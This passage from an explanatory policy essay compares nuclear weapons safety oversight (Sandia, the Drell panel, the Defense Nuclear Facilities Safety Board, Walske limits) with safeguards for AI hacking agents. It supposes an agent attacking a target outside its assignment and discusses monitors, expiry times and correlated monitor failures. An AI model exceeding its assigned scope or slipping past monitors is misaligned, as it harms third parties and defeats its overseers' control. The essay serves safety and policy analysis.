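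Stevens, who spent three decades in the field, also shows how much depended on individual managers. In 1967 Bob Reed, a Sandia representative, objected to the safety plan for an underground nuclear test in New Mexico. His side won, and the test was postponed. The test director then tried to have Reed removed from future study groups, but Reed's superior refused. Around the same time, another Sandia employee, Tom Brumleve, wrote a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". Managers recalled it and kept a single copy in the files, but it still led to a broader internal debate.

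The Drell panel thought the system favored the customer, the military service that wanted the weapon. Most members of the study groups reported to that service, which the panel called a career conflict of interest. The Energy Department was also a weak counterweight, because its top weapons post had been vacant or temporarily filled for more than three years. The panel proposed joint "red teams" that would challenge every design and could take unresolved disagreements directly to both cabinet secretaries. It also wanted the builder to bear the burden of proof that a weapon was safe.

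Even the old nuclear system divided power more clearly than the June 2026 order, which gives the NSA several roles, because a second agency had a formal say. But both agencies wanted the weapon to succeed. Congress added an outside body with no stake in the weapon only in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board after serious safety problems at the weapons plants.

The board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It can inspect the Energy Department's weapons plants and publish recommendations, and the energy secretary has to respond in public. But the secretary may reject the advice, and the board can't fine a plant or close it. The law also excludes the safety of the weapons from the board's work, so it could not have ordered a change to the W88. Unlike METR, the outside group that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, the board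 does have a legal right to information about the sites it oversees.

### Could an AI agent have a Walske limit?

An agency could write a similar limit for an AI agent. For example, if an agent on a foreign network finds a promising target outside its assignment, the chance that it attacks that target must be below one in a million. Like the nuclear limits, this one assumes the dangerous situation has already arisen and restricts only unintended behavior. The Army could add it to ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements without asking for a less capable agent.

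Testing an AI agent would be easier in one respect, because a developer can run a simulated network far more often than Sandia could crash a bomber. If an agent never fails in *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, which is expensive but possible. The result would hold only for situations like those in the simulation.

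Engineers can't list everything that might go wrong with an AI agent, and Weaver shows that the range of possible accidents was too large to list for bombs as well. Sandia succeeded without predicting the accident because every nuclear detonation needs certain parts to work, and engineers could isolate those parts or make them fail early. Nobody has found comparable parts in an AI model, which would have to be necessary for harmful actions but not for useful ones.

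A bomb also doesn't gain new abilities after assembly. Some bombs let the crew choose among several yields, but the designers know the highest one. An AI agent's abilities can change a great deal with new tools, as Booz Allen found when an attack harness made a low-ranked model rival the best one. A safety finding for a warhead can stay valid for years if the parts age well, but one for an agent may be outdated by the next software update.

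Frequency also matters more for AI agents than for nuclear weapons. The military tries to keep nuclear weapons out of accidents, so a one-in-a-million chance per accident adds up to a very small risk. An agency might run an agent a million times a month. If every run put the agent in a tempting situation, one that just met the limit would still misbehave about once a month.

The biggest difference between a bomb and a hacking agent is that the bomb is supposed to do nothing until someone arms it. A strong link can block every signal except a rare code, because for almost all of the weapon's life any detonation is a mistake. A hacking agent has to find flaws, take over accounts and move between machines throughout its mission. It uses the same skills on the wrong network, so a safeguard that blocks those skills also blocks the mission. The safeguard has to recognize whether it has the right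 target, and an adversary may disguise it.

Some parts of the nuclear approach should still work. An expiry time resembles a weak link, because it disables the agent whether or not anyone knows what has gone wrong. An agency could also use two monitors to catch an agent that strays. If each misses one case in a thousand and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a million. But two copies of the same AI model would probably miss many of the same cases, so the second monitor would add much less protection.
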